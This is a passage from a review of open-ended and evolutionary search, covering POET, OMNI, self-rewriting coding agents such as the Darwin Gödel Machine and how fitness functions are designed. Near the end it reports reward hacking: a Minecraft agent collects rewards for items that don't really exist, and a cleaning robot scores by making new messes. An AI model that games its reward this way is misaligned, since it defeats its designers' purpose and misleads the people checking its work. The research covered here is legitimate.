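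A television showing random static never repeats a picture, so it would pass a test that required only continuing novelty. It fails the test of Hughes and colleagues because the observer soon learns that every pixel is random, and from then on no picture is harder to predict than any other. If someone keeps switching to a channel with a new, arbitrary kind of noise, the novelty returns, but the series is no longer learnable because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

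AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, improved by playing against itself. Its moves surprised expert players, who learned from them, but it kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied its earlier ones. To those experts, its successive strategies were novel and learnable. A perfect player would find nothing new in them, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn from them. Even for an expert, the novelty can't last forever, because a network of fixed size can represent only a finite number of strategies. Hughes and colleagues allow for this by calling a system open-ended up to a time horizon.

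Biological evolution inspired all these definitions, but it may not meet the strict version of this one. Descendants resemble their ancestors, so a longer record usually helps an observer predict what comes next. But someone who had watched dinosaurs dominate the land for over 100 million years would probably have predicted more dinosaurs, with growing confidence, until their extinction. Hughes and colleagues also suggest a weaker condition that evolution is more likely to meet, which is that more experience is unlikely to increase the observer's error. Growing complexity is also hard to use as a test of open-endedness, because many parasites are simpler than their ancestors.

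### POET

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, evolve obstacle courses together with the neural networks that steer a simulated two-legged robot through them. A course's genotype is a short list of numbers, which set the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of the ground. Each course has its own agent, meaning a network that controls the robot. The method works as follows:

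1. Start with flat ground and an agent with random weights.
2. Train every agent on its own course, using evolution strategies.
3. From time to time, make changed copies of courses whose agents score at least 200, which usually means that the robot reaches the end.
4. Test the parent course's agent on each new course. Reject the course as too hard if the agent scores below 50 and as too easy if it scores above 300, and give priority to unusual courses.
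5. Regularly try out every agent on the other courses. If a visiting agent does better than the course's own agent, replace the course's agent with a copy of the visitor.
6. When there are too many courses (more than 20 in the main experiment), remove the oldest.

An agent solves a course if it reaches the end with a score of at least 230. Wang and colleagues trained new agents directly on each of five difficult courses that POET had invented and solved. They used the same training method and made five attempts per course.

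| Course | Best score from direct training |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very tall steps | 24.0 |
| Gaps and stumps together | 19.2 |

Agents lose 100 points for falling, so the directly trained agents learned to walk up to a serious obstacle and stand still. POET's agents had learned to cross easier obstacles first.

The comparison favours POET because Wang and colleagues chose courses that POET had already solved, and the Picbreeder experiment had the same problem. Wang and colleagues also tried a more demanding control, which began training on flat ground and moved to courses gradually more like the target. With as much training as POET had used to reach the same course, this control often solved the easiest of three classes of difficult course, but it couldn't match POET on the two harder classes.

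The strongest evidence comes from three runs in which agents couldn't move between courses. Agents in these runs solved no courses in the hardest class, while agents in the normal runs solved some. Each normal run included roughly 19,000 attempts to replace a course's agent, and about half of them succeeded.

In one case, an agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle on its knees. Its descendant on a course with small stumps kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the standing agent back to the flat course, where it scored 349 after further training. The kneeling agent scored only 309 with the same amount of training.

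Like the cells of MAP-Elites, POET's courses let an agent survive by being the best on just one of them.

A run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, or roughly seven years on a single core, even though the robot was simple and two-dimensional. Gap widths and stump heights were also capped, so POET would eventually run out of harder courses. *Enhanced POET* (2020), on a later version, says that the original still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimization.

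### Letting a language model decide what is interesting

POET rejects courses that are too easy or too hard, but a course of the right difficulty can still teach almost nothing new. For example, a robot could keep learning to arrange cutlery in slightly different ways forever. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to filter out such tasks, on the grounds that the model has learned from human writing what people find interesting.

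OMNI measures learning progress by keeping a fast and a slow running average of the agent's success rate on each task. A large gap between the two means the agent is improving quickly or forgetting, and OMNI chooses tasks with large gaps more often. Based on which tasks the agent already does well, a language model labels other tasks interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001, so a boring task with ten times as much learning progress as an interesting one is still 100 times less likely to be chosen.

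One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring variations, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks impossible for the agent. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

| How the program chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
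| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 |

OMNI learned more tasks in total, even though it rarely practised the boring ones. But the boring tasks were easy to identify, because the researchers had made most of them by adding numbers to the interesting ones. The experiment shows that a language model can recognize near-repeats, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can recognize a stepping stone whose use nobody has discovered.

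OMNI also needs somebody to supply a world. Its successor, which Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, describe, writes new worlds as code:

1. It picks a task from an archive, finds similar tasks that agents have solved or failed, and asks a language model for an interesting new one.
2. A language model writes the code for the world, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. It gets up to five tries to fix code that doesn't compile.
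3. Another language-model check compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different.
4. An agent trains on the task by reinforcement learning, and a success detector checks the result.
5. The task goes into the archive, marked as solved or failed.

The archive keeps failed tasks because they help the language model judge what the agents can't yet do. In principle, the code could describe any world that a computer can simulate, but in the experiments all the worlds ran in one physics simulator, and the robot had only six actions. Faldor and colleagues say the system has the potential to keep inventing endlessly, but they don't claim to have observed this.

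### Changing environments and evolvability

POET and OMNI change agents' tasks to give them new things to learn. Experiments in Avida, the system of self-copying programs that Covert used to study harmful mutations, suggest that changing the environment can also make a population better at evolving.

In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) switched populations of up to 22,500 programs between two environments. Each environment rewarded tasks that the other penalized, so a mutation could be harmful in one and beneficial in the other. After about 30,000 generations, they took the most common program from each population and made every version of it that differed by one or two mutations, more than three million in all. They then counted how many of these were perfectly adapted to the other environment.

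| Environment | Median number of mutants adapted to the other environment |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 |
| Switched about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Switched about every 30 generations | 45,802.5 |
| Changed at random about every 30 generations | 16 |

The populations whose environment switched every 30 generations had evolved to a boundary in the space of genotypes, where one or two mutations could often turn a program suited to one environment into one suited to the other. This happened only when the same environments recurred. Random environmental changes at the same pace had almost no effect on the count.

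In other runs, the mutation rate could also evolve. It ended up about 125 times as high in populations whose environment switched every 30 generations as in those whose environment stayed constant. Kumawat and colleagues then gave the programs 127 new tasks. Descendants of programs with the high evolved rates learned about 42 of them, compared with 30 for descendants of the original ancestor. Programs that had evolved at a fixed mutation rate showed no such differences until the researchers gave them the evolved rates. The nearby mutants therefore helped with familiar environments, and the higher mutation rates helped with new ones.

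Harsh changes can also make a population worse at adapting to new environments. In *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019) found that populations in harsh, regularly changing environments had more alternative phenotypes within reach of a mutation. But populations that had experienced milder changes adapted better to entirely new environments. The harsh changes repeatedly killed much of the population, which left it less diverse.

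These experiments show how harmful variants can become useful without a rule to protect them, when the environment changes before they disappear. They also needed a lot of time. A population whose environment switched every 30 generations went through about 1,000 switches, far more than a program search with a few hundred evaluations could manage. Avida programs can't sense which environment they are in, and the rewards ruled out generalists that did well in both. An AI agent can often read its task and adjust its behaviour, so it may have less need to evolve this flexibility.

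### AI-generating algorithms

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, argues that open-ended search could lead to general AI, meaning AI at least as smart as humans. An AI-generating algorithm would start with something simple and learn as much as possible for itself. The argument has six main steps:

1. Learned systems tend to replace hand-designed ones. Computer vision researchers used to write programs that detected edges and textures, but since about 2012 networks that learn their own features have done better.
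2. Evolution has already produced human intelligence with a simple algorithm, so an algorithm can do it.
3. An AI-generating algorithm would have to learn three things: the structure of the network, the way the network learns, and the environments it learns in.
4. Those environments must keep changing. Playing Go against itself will never teach a program to write poetry, however long it plays.
5. Nobody can steer such a search by scoring intelligence directly. Bacteria would all fail an IQ test, so the scores wouldn't show which of them to breed from.
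6. An AI-generating algorithm can easily use more computing power as it becomes available, whereas the usual approach needs people to invent and combine what may be hundreds of separate parts.

Clune concludes that an AI-generating algorithm is more likely than the usual approach to produce general AI first, but he is very uncertain and recommends working on both.

Evolution proves that the approach is possible, but not that anyone has enough computation to carry it out. Clune acknowledges that natural evolution used an unfathomable amount of computation and hopes that researchers can find a shortcut by copying only its key ingredients. Nobody knows how much computation this would save. There is also a selection effect. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence evolved, so they would find that it had evolved on their own planet even if this almost never happens elsewhere.

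The fourth and fifth steps are persuasive, but if intelligence can't be the score, the algorithm needs another way to choose which environments to make. Clune calls this a wide-open question and has no firm answer. POET chooses environments at the right level of difficulty, and OMNI also uses a language model to judge them.

Using a language model saves a great deal of searching but makes the system dependent on human work. The model's judgments of what is interesting are based on what people have already written, so the system may reject a stepping stone that looks pointless to people. Hughes and colleagues consider this dependence an advantage, because the space of possible inventions is enormous and people need results they can understand and use. They also note that the recent growth in AI's general abilities has come mainly from training on internet data. This counts against Clune's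 forecast, though it leaves room for open-ended methods that build on models trained this way.

### How long does the novelty last?

The most practical objection is that these systems stop producing anything new. AdA, a Google DeepMind agent from 2023, trained in a three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants, and its training program favoured the tasks it could learn most from. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the size of the network and the limited variety of the tasks, despite their number. They think AdA would almost certainly stop being open-ended with ten times as much computing.

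More recent projects try to avoid such limits by letting agents rewrite their own methods. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this for coding agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to optimizers, which are programs that search for the best solution to a problem. One agent edits the optimizer's code, and a second edits the first agent's instructions and its own. The system stores every version in a tree and chooses parents by their score and by how many children they already have. Versions that crash are excluded, but every other version has some chance of becoming a parent, however low its score.

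Starting from a basic design, the system produced optimizers that outperformed leading human-designed ones on three kinds of problem. Yu and colleagues call the process open-ended, but each run lasted only 100 steps and worked towards a fixed score on a fixed set of problems. An ordinary search can also improve its score over 100 steps. To show open-endedness as Hughes and colleagues define it, the researchers would have to check whether an observer who had studied the earlier optimizers still found later ones surprising and could learn from them. That check also matters for safety, because people can't properly oversee a system once they no longer understand what it makes.

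## Do self-improving agents gain from keeping weaker versions?

Coding agents that rewrite their own code are a hard test of whether keeping weaker candidates helps. A run produces perhaps a hundred agents, so it has room for only a few children of weak ones. But a language model makes the changes, so a weak parent's next child is much more likely to be an improvement than it would be under random mutation.

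### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, rely on tests instead. Their search starts with one simple agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The model's weights never change, only the code around it. Each iteration works like this:

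1. The search program picks a parent from an archive. An agent's chance rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature, and writes the feature into a copy of its code.
3. The search program tests the child on ten coding tasks, and on more tasks if it does well enough.
4. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

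The archive therefore keeps harmful variants and excludes only lethal ones, which were common. In the main run, only 51% of the new agents could still edit code.

A simplified version of the parent rule, with invented numbers, divides each agent's score by one more than its number of children:

| Agent | Score | Children | Score ÷ (children + 1) | Chance of becoming the next parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
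| A | 50% | 4 | 0.10 | 1 in 6 |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.40 | 4 in 6 |
| C | 20% | 1 | 0.10 | 1 in 6 |

Agent A has the best score, but B is four times as likely to become the next parent because it has no children yet. C could still be chosen despite its low score.

Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, where an agent must edit real Python projects, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which has coding tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The agents learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best one. The gains on SWE-bench carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0% of the tasks with the original code and 59.5% with the evolved code.

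The best agent's Polyglot score of 38.0% comes from only 50 tasks. On the full benchmark it scored 30.7%, while the starting agent scored about the same on both. A drop like this often happens when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores, because the highest score is usually due partly to luck.

### Removing the archive

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the method:

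| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always breeds from the best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always breeds from the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The version without an archive, which always continued from the latest working agent, made almost no progress. This is weak evidence for keeping poor agents, because that version also discarded its good ones. This version resembles comma selection with a single offspring, which accepts every change, good or bad.

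A version that always breeds from the best-scoring agent is a fairer comparison. It made about two-thirds of the full method's gain on both benchmarks, so roughly a third depended on breeding from other agents as well. The gap on Polyglot is only four tasks out of 50. However, three runs of the full method averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the simpler version's score of 30.0% would be unusually low for the full method.

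Even this comparison doesn't isolate the value of weak agents. The full method also stops one parent from using up all the attempts, so a search that took turns among its five best agents might do just as well. These runs don't show how low a parent can rank and still be worth breeding from.

The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent gives more direct evidence, because it includes two agents, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A search that always bred from the best scorer would have passed over both. But as Covert's replays showed, a harmful step in a successful lineage often makes no significant difference to the outcome. Zhang and colleagues didn't rerun the search from the parents of those two agents to see whether it would have succeeded without them.

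*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to tasks other than coding. A hyperagent is a single program that contains both the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes, so it can also rewrite how it improves itself. The team ran each version five times for 100 iterations. The agents predicted which research papers a conference would accept and wrote reward functions for training a simulated robot.

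| Version | Paper review, median | Robot rewards, median |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| With an archive | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The versions with and without an archive differ by a statistically significant amount, and the five repeats make this more reliable than a single run. But here too, each new agent replaced its predecessor in the version without an archive, so the search could lose an improvement as soon as it found one. For example, the starting agent scored zero on paper review only because its answers were in the wrong format, and a search without an archive could fix the format and then break it again. The experiment shows that a self-modifying agent needs a way to return to its better versions, which elitist selection would also provide.

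### Judging parents by their descendants

If weak agents are sometimes good parents, it would help to know which ones. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that the search should choose parents by how their descendants perform, because an agent's own score is a poor guide. They named their system after the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "clade" for an ancestor and all its descendants.

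The quantity they want to know is the best score that an agent's clade will have reached by the end of the search. They estimate it by pooling all the test results in the clade so far:

estimate = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

Here is an invented example in which every agent has taken 20 tests:

| Agent | Own result | Two children | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 and 4 | 24 of 60 (40%) |
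| B | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 and 13 | 33 of 60 (55%) |

A search that ranked agents by their own scores would choose A, whose children are getting worse. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B. It uses Thompson sampling rather than taking the highest estimate, because an estimate from a few tests may be far off. For each clade, the program draws a random pass rate from the range that the clade's results make plausible, then breeds from the agent with the highest draw. The range is wide for a clade with few tests, so even one with poor early results gets some further chances.

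Wang and colleagues tested whether an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. They took finished search trees from their own system, from the Darwin Gödel Machine, and from SICA, an earlier self-improving coding agent, and compared each agent with the best score among its descendants. The table shows the correlations, which give more weight to agents that had taken more tests.

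| Predictor | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Own score, in SICA's tree | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Own score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine's tree | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Clade estimate, in the Huxley-Gödel Machine's tree | 0.78 | 0.63 |

A correlation of 0.44 means the agents' own scores account for about 20% of the variation in how well their descendants did, and one of 0.27 means about 8%. Wang and colleagues left the branch with the best descendant out of the clade estimate so that it wasn't predicting part of itself. The clade estimate's advantage is less clear without the weighting. Its correlation drops to 0.51 on SWE-bench, compared with 0.44 for own scores in SICA's tree, though it rises to 0.87 on Polyglot. Each row also comes from a different tree, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

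In *CATArena*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write programs for games such as chess and bridge and revise them over several rounds of a tournament. Similarly, how much an agent improved was not strictly correlated with how well it did at the start.

With 800 tests per run, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score on 60 SWE-bench tasks from 40% to 56.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, and SICA reached 50.0% before repeated errors stopped it. On Polyglot, the three systems started from 20.3% and reached 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4% respectively. The Huxley-Gödel Machine beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by only about two tasks on each benchmark, but it used much less computation, with 517 processor-hours instead of 1,231 on SWE-bench and 347 instead of 2,385 on Polyglot.

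Choosing better parents may not be the main reason for either result. The Huxley-Gödel Machine tests agents one task at a time and can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. Its rule for when to create new agents allows about 55 of them in 800 tests, while a search that gave each agent 60 tests would test only 13. It also runs many tests and modifications in parallel. An experiment that kept all these features but chose parents by their own scores would show how much the clade estimate contributes.

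### Evolved training algorithms

The clearest case of a weak version leading to a strong one is in a search for better training methods. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, had a language model propose changes to GRPO, the reinforcement learning method compared with evolution strategies earlier. Their system, POISE, used each new algorithm to train the same small model on maths problems, then stored the code, the results and a written analysis of what went right or wrong. It evaluated 64 algorithms, and the best raised the overall score from 47.8 to 52.5.

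POISE chose three parents in each round, partly by their scores and partly by a prediction of how good their descendants would be. Xia and colleagues looked back at 21 comparable rounds. In 11 of them, the best descendant came from a parent other than the one with the highest score.

The top scorer among the three parents produced the best descendant in ten of the 21 rounds, and a lower-scoring parent did so in the other 11. If scores didn't predict which parent would do best, the expected split would be about seven and 14. The result is a good reason to keep several parents, but it doesn't show that weaker parents are better than strong ones. There were also too few rounds to show clearly that the scores helped predict the best parent.

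In one round, the three parents scored 47.3, 45.2 and 44.2, all below the original GRPO. The lowest scorer, BN-GRPO, was the ancestor of the best algorithm in the search, while the branch from the highest-scoring parent peaked at 48.4. BN-GRPO made training more stable but weakened the signal from rare correct answers to hard problems. To fix this, a later version changed how it scaled rewards, and it scored 50.9. The next version also left badly formatted answers out of its statistics and scored 52.5.

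Scores this close together call for some caution, because solving one more AIME problem raises the overall score by about 0.7 and the cost of training limited repeat runs. Most of the final gain came from the 2025 AIME, where the trained model solved 13 of 30 problems instead of 8.

### Learning from agents that don't become parents

BN-GRPO may have been useful because the language model could identify its flaws. A weak version can provide this kind of information even if the search never breeds from it. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of information directly. Its system builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine and gives an agent more information when it rewrites itself. Sometimes the system shows the agent its own attempts at two different tasks, which helps it tell a general weakness from a one-off mistake. At other times, the system shows it how an agent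 from another lineage tackled a task that the first agent failed.

The system improved from 50.8% to 93.2% on a set of about 60 Polyglot tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% with the same number of tests and new agents. Without the comparisons between lineages, the system reached only 74.6%. This suggests that keeping records from several lineages helps, even lineages that are behind overall, because an agent with a lower total may still have solved a task that a higher-scoring agent failed.

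The size of the effect is uncertain, though. Without the comparisons between tasks, the system reached 79.7%. Removing either kind of comparison therefore brought it back to roughly the level of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which has neither. It would be odd if each kind were useless without the other. Differences between single runs could easily explain part of this, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could run only a few repeats.

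### Do simpler methods do as well?

All these comparisons are between one evolutionary method and another. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, asked whether evolution was needed at all. In their experiments, a "meta-agent" (a language model that designs agents) wrote a series of agents to answer questions on four benchmarks. They varied what the meta-agent saw before each new design:

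- the seven original agents and every design so far;
- only the seven original agents, so that each new design was independent of the others;
- the seven best agents so far, which is the evolutionary version.

For each version, they picked the agent with the best training score and tested it on new questions. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Benchmark | Best original agent | All designs | Independent | Evolutionary |
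|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Maths in several languages | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| General knowledge | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Independent designs did as well as evolved ones. The meta-agent did worse when shown every earlier design, including weak ones, than when shown none. The independent designs also together answered more questions correctly, counting a question if at least one agent got it right.

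The cost results are even less favourable to evolution. El and colleagues added the cost of designing an agent to the cost of using it, and calculated how many questions it would have to handle before a correct answer became cheaper than with the best original agent. Independent designs broke even after about 15,000 questions on two of the four benchmarks, while the evolutionary version did not break even on any.

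These results don't rule out stepping stones in longer searches. The evolutionary version always used the best agents as parents, so it didn't test breeding from weak ones. The meta-agent also stayed the same throughout, whereas a self-modifying agent can get better at making changes. That seems to matter, because in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench experiments, the final score fell from 50.0% to 39.0% when the original agent made all the changes. But anyone who claims that an archive helps should compare it with spending the same money on independent attempts.

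*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that evolving an agent's code and instructions did not consistently beat giving the unchanged agent more computation for each task. The study also found that the gains carried over poorly to new tasks.

### Better scores can hide losses

*Beneath the Surface* examines 16 evolved agents, produced by four evolutionary methods, each tried with two kinds of agent on two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues ran every final agent and its starting version eight times on each task. Eleven of the final agents had a higher average success rate than their starting versions, and five had a lower one. Eight of the 11 improved agents also cost more per attempt.

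All 16 agents had become able to solve some tasks and unable to solve others, counting a task as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in eight tries. One agent's average success rate rose by 5.2 points even though it could no longer solve ten tasks that its starting version had solved.

An agent with a lower score can be worth keeping because it may pass tests that its parent fails. Suppose a parent passes 43 tests and its child passes 41, including six that the parent fails. The child is a harmful variant by total score, but a later agent might combine its abilities with the parent's. A rule that admits only agents with a higher total would discard the child. Wang and colleagues found that stricter admission rules can discard useful versions, including some stronger ones.

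They also took four pools of existing agents and used the same procedure to breed new agents from different members of each pool. The top scorer did not produce the largest average improvement in any of the four. This fits the Huxley-Gödel Machine's correlations, but a top scorer also has less room to improve, and its recorded score may be partly luck, which makes it harder for its children to beat.

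Deliberately keeping agents with different strengths doesn't always help, however. GEPA, one of the four methods, selects candidates that complement one another, but it improved the average success rate in only two of its four cases. The methods differ in too many ways for this to be strong evidence against the idea.

### Backtracking in PACEvolve

A search can also keep its old versions and return to them only when it gets stuck. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) do this in *PACEvolve*, a system that evolves programs, like AlphaEvolve. They noticed that searches that didn't make quick progress at the start rarely recovered. They think this happens because the language model's prompt fills up with summaries of failed attempts, and the model keeps proposing ideas similar to those in the prompt.

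To detect when a search is stuck, PACEvolve measures how much of the remaining distance to the target each step closes. If lower scores are better, s is the best score after a step and r is the target, the progress at step t is

R_t = (s_{t−1} − s_t) / (s_{t−1} − r)

With a target of 0, an improvement from 10 to 8 and one from 1 to 0.8 both count as progress of 0.2. If there is no improvement, the progress is 0. The program then keeps a running average:

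m_t = β · m_{t−1} + (1 − β) · R_t

When m falls below a threshold, the search returns to an earlier state and clears the later history from the prompt. It picks the state at random, with a preference for early ones. For example, if β is 0.9, m is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.02, the search backtracks after 22 steps without improvement.

When PACEvolve returns to an early state, it usually continues from a worse program. It does this only when the current line has stopped improving, whereas some searches accept worse programs at random. If several islands are running, a stuck island may instead copy from one that has made more progress.

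Yan and colleagues tested each part of the system on a task in which a program had to recover a physical equation from data. They ran each version ten times for 1,000 steps. Removing poor ideas from the prompt improved the average and best results, but some runs still got stuck. Adding backtracking kept runs from getting stuck but made the best ones slightly worse, because it took steps away from searches that were already doing well. Also letting islands copy from one another improved the average a good deal, and still no runs got stuck.

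Backtracking therefore did more to protect against poor results than to improve the best ones. It's also unclear how much the old programs helped, because every return to one also cleared the prompt. A run that cleared the prompt but kept the current program would separate the two effects.

PACEvolve and the experiments of El and colleagues both suggest that storing weak versions has a different effect from showing them all to the language model. The search can return to stored versions, but a prompt full of failures seems to make the model's next proposal worse.

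### Could it just be noise?

Some parents look worse than their rivals but are just as good. Keeping them helps the search because it avoids acting on a false result, and this benefit doesn't depend on crossing a fitness valley. Xu and colleagues gave the same reason for being slow to replace weak models in population-based training.

In the repeated tests in *Beneath the Surface*, the same agent attempted the same 89 or 97 tasks eight times, and its success rate typically varied by about three percentage points from one attempt to the next. With 60 tasks, the variation would be about four points. A child that is truly three points better than its parent would then score lower than the parent in about three out of ten comparisons. If either of the two dips in the Darwin Gödel Machine's winning lineage was only a few points deep, the lower-scoring child could actually have been better than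 its parent.

Noise also weakens correlations, by an amount that depends on how much the agents' true scores vary. Suppose that good agents always have equally good descendants and that the noise has a standard deviation of four points. If the true scores have a standard deviation of six points, the measured correlation between agents' scores and their descendants' scores would be about 0.7. That is well above the 0.27 to 0.44 that Wang and colleagues found for own scores, which would suggest that noise doesn't fully explain the low correlations. But if the true scores have a standard deviation of only three points, noise alone would bring the correlation down to 0.36, which is within that range.

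The clade estimate has an advantage whatever explains stepping stones, because it pools results from many more tests than a single agent takes. Wang and colleagues mention this benefit in the Huxley-Gödel Machine paper. Some of the estimate's predictive power may therefore come from measuring the family's quality more accurately, and some from detecting agents that are unusually good at improving.

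If keeping low scorers helps because noisy scores underrate some good agents, the search should retest promising agents before deciding which to breed from, and the benefit of keeping low scorers should shrink as the number of tests grows. If low-scoring agents really are stepping stones to better ones, the benefit should remain even when the scores are very accurate.

### Could large edits do the same job?

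A language model can also make several changes at once, so a search may not need weaker intermediate versions. A blind search needed about 2.7 million trials to jump the three-bit valley in the section on acceptance rules. If a language model had a 30% chance of making each of three necessary changes in the same edit, it would succeed about once in 37 tries, which fits into an 80-iteration run. If it needed ten changes at once, it would take about 170,000 tries, and intermediate versions would matter again.

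Some of the results fit this explanation. The Darwin Gödel Machine still made two-thirds of its gain when it always bred from the best-scoring agent, and El and colleagues' independent designs matched the evolved ones. In both cases, the model often seems to have reached a better design without first going through a worse one.

However, a model that can make a large edit won't necessarily make the right one. Yan and colleagues point out that language models can rewrite a whole solution but tend to stay close to the ideas in their prompt. Ambitious edits can also break the agent, and nearly half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's new agents could no longer edit code. With BN-GRPO, the useful second change became apparent only after the first had shown its weakness in training, so greater skill at editing would not have revealed it in advance.

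A direct test would limit the size of each edit and compare searches with and without low-scoring parents. If large edits let a search skip low-scoring intermediate versions, low-scoring parents should help most when edits are small. The test would need many repeats with accurate scores, which would be slow because a single SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine takes about two weeks.

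## Designing a fitness function, and what happens when it is only a proxy

More testing makes a score less noisy, but it doesn't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. A search that keeps weak candidates depends on its fitness function as much as one that keeps only the best, because "weak" means having a low score.

### What a fitness function has to do

A fitness function should rank candidates correctly. It should also separate very bad candidates from slightly less bad ones, so that a search starting far from the goal can still make progress. It should take little compute, because a search may run it thousands of times. And it should be hard to exploit, so that a candidate can't score well without doing the task.

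Some selection methods use only the ranking, but others also depend on the size of the scores. In the x² example, the best string had 49% of the roulette wheel. Adding 1,000 points to every score would leave the ranking unchanged but cut that share to 30%, making selection much weaker.

A search can be much faster if the fitness function rewards progress even when candidates are far from the goal. Suppose the goal is a string of 100 ones. If the function gives a point for each correct bit, the problem is called OneMax, and the search takes about 450 trials. If it rewards only the complete string, the search has to find that string by chance, which takes about 10³⁰ trials.

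The requirements for a good fitness function conflict with each other. A short test is quick but noisy, and a graded score gives more guidance but also more ways to earn points without finishing the job. The most accurate test may be to have people use the program for a month, which is far too slow. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, lists the trade-off between a score's accuracy and the resources needed to obtain it among the main safety problems for evolutionary methods.

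In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used OpenEvolve to improve computer systems such as schedulers and databases. Most of their searches took a few hours and cost at most tens of dollars, because a simulator could score each program. In their experience, the method works badly when evaluation is slow. Compressing a model's weights, for example, could take more than 12 hours per cycle.

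### Partial credit

Designers usually guide candidates that are far from the goal by awarding points for partial progress. This can go wrong, as in a standard example Lehman repeats, where a cleaning robot that earns a point for each mess it cleans up can score highest by making new messes.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, describes a similar case in Minecraft. OpenAI rewarded an agent for obtaining each item it would need to get a diamond. The agent found that if it clicked on an item in the recipe book and quickly closed the inventory, the item would appear without being real. It collected the reward for a crafting table but had no table to work on, so it couldn't make a pickaxe. This agent used reinforcement learning, but evolution would favour the same trick. A safer rule would give credit for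 a crafting table only when the agent uses it to make something.

Partial progress can also be real but useless. Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-to-Capability*, studied agents that teach themselves Gomoku, a board game in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. One agent learned to make a row of four with both ends free, which normally wins on the next move. It did this in none of 20 games at first, and in all 20 after learning. But a script the agent had written for itself put blocking the opponent ahead of winning, and the agent missed the winning move in every game.

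Language models can also use feedback more detailed than a single number. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, had agents write programs that find the short DNA patterns to which proteins bind. Over ten runs of each kind, agents that saw a separate result for each protein reached an average best score of 0.861, compared with 0.823 for agents that saw only a total. However, these scores come from the quick test on which the agents were trying to do better, and it turned out to be a poor guide to the programs' quality.

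### Several objectives

Designers often want more than one thing, and the simplest solution is a weighted sum. Cheng and colleagues evolved a program that reorders a table before a language model reads it row by row. The model can reuse its earlier work when consecutive rows start with the same text, and the "hit rate" measures how much it can reuse. Their score was

0.5 × hit rate + 0.5 × 1/(1 + runtime)

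When runtime is measured in seconds, cutting it from 1 to 0.3 adds as much to the score as raising the hit rate from 0.70 to 0.97. The final program ran three times as fast as the original with about the same hit rate, as one would expect from this formula. Cheng and colleagues say that on another problem they struggled to decide how much weight to give speed.

A Pareto front avoids choosing weights. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The front consists of all the candidates that no other candidate dominates. In this invented example, each test is a separate objective:

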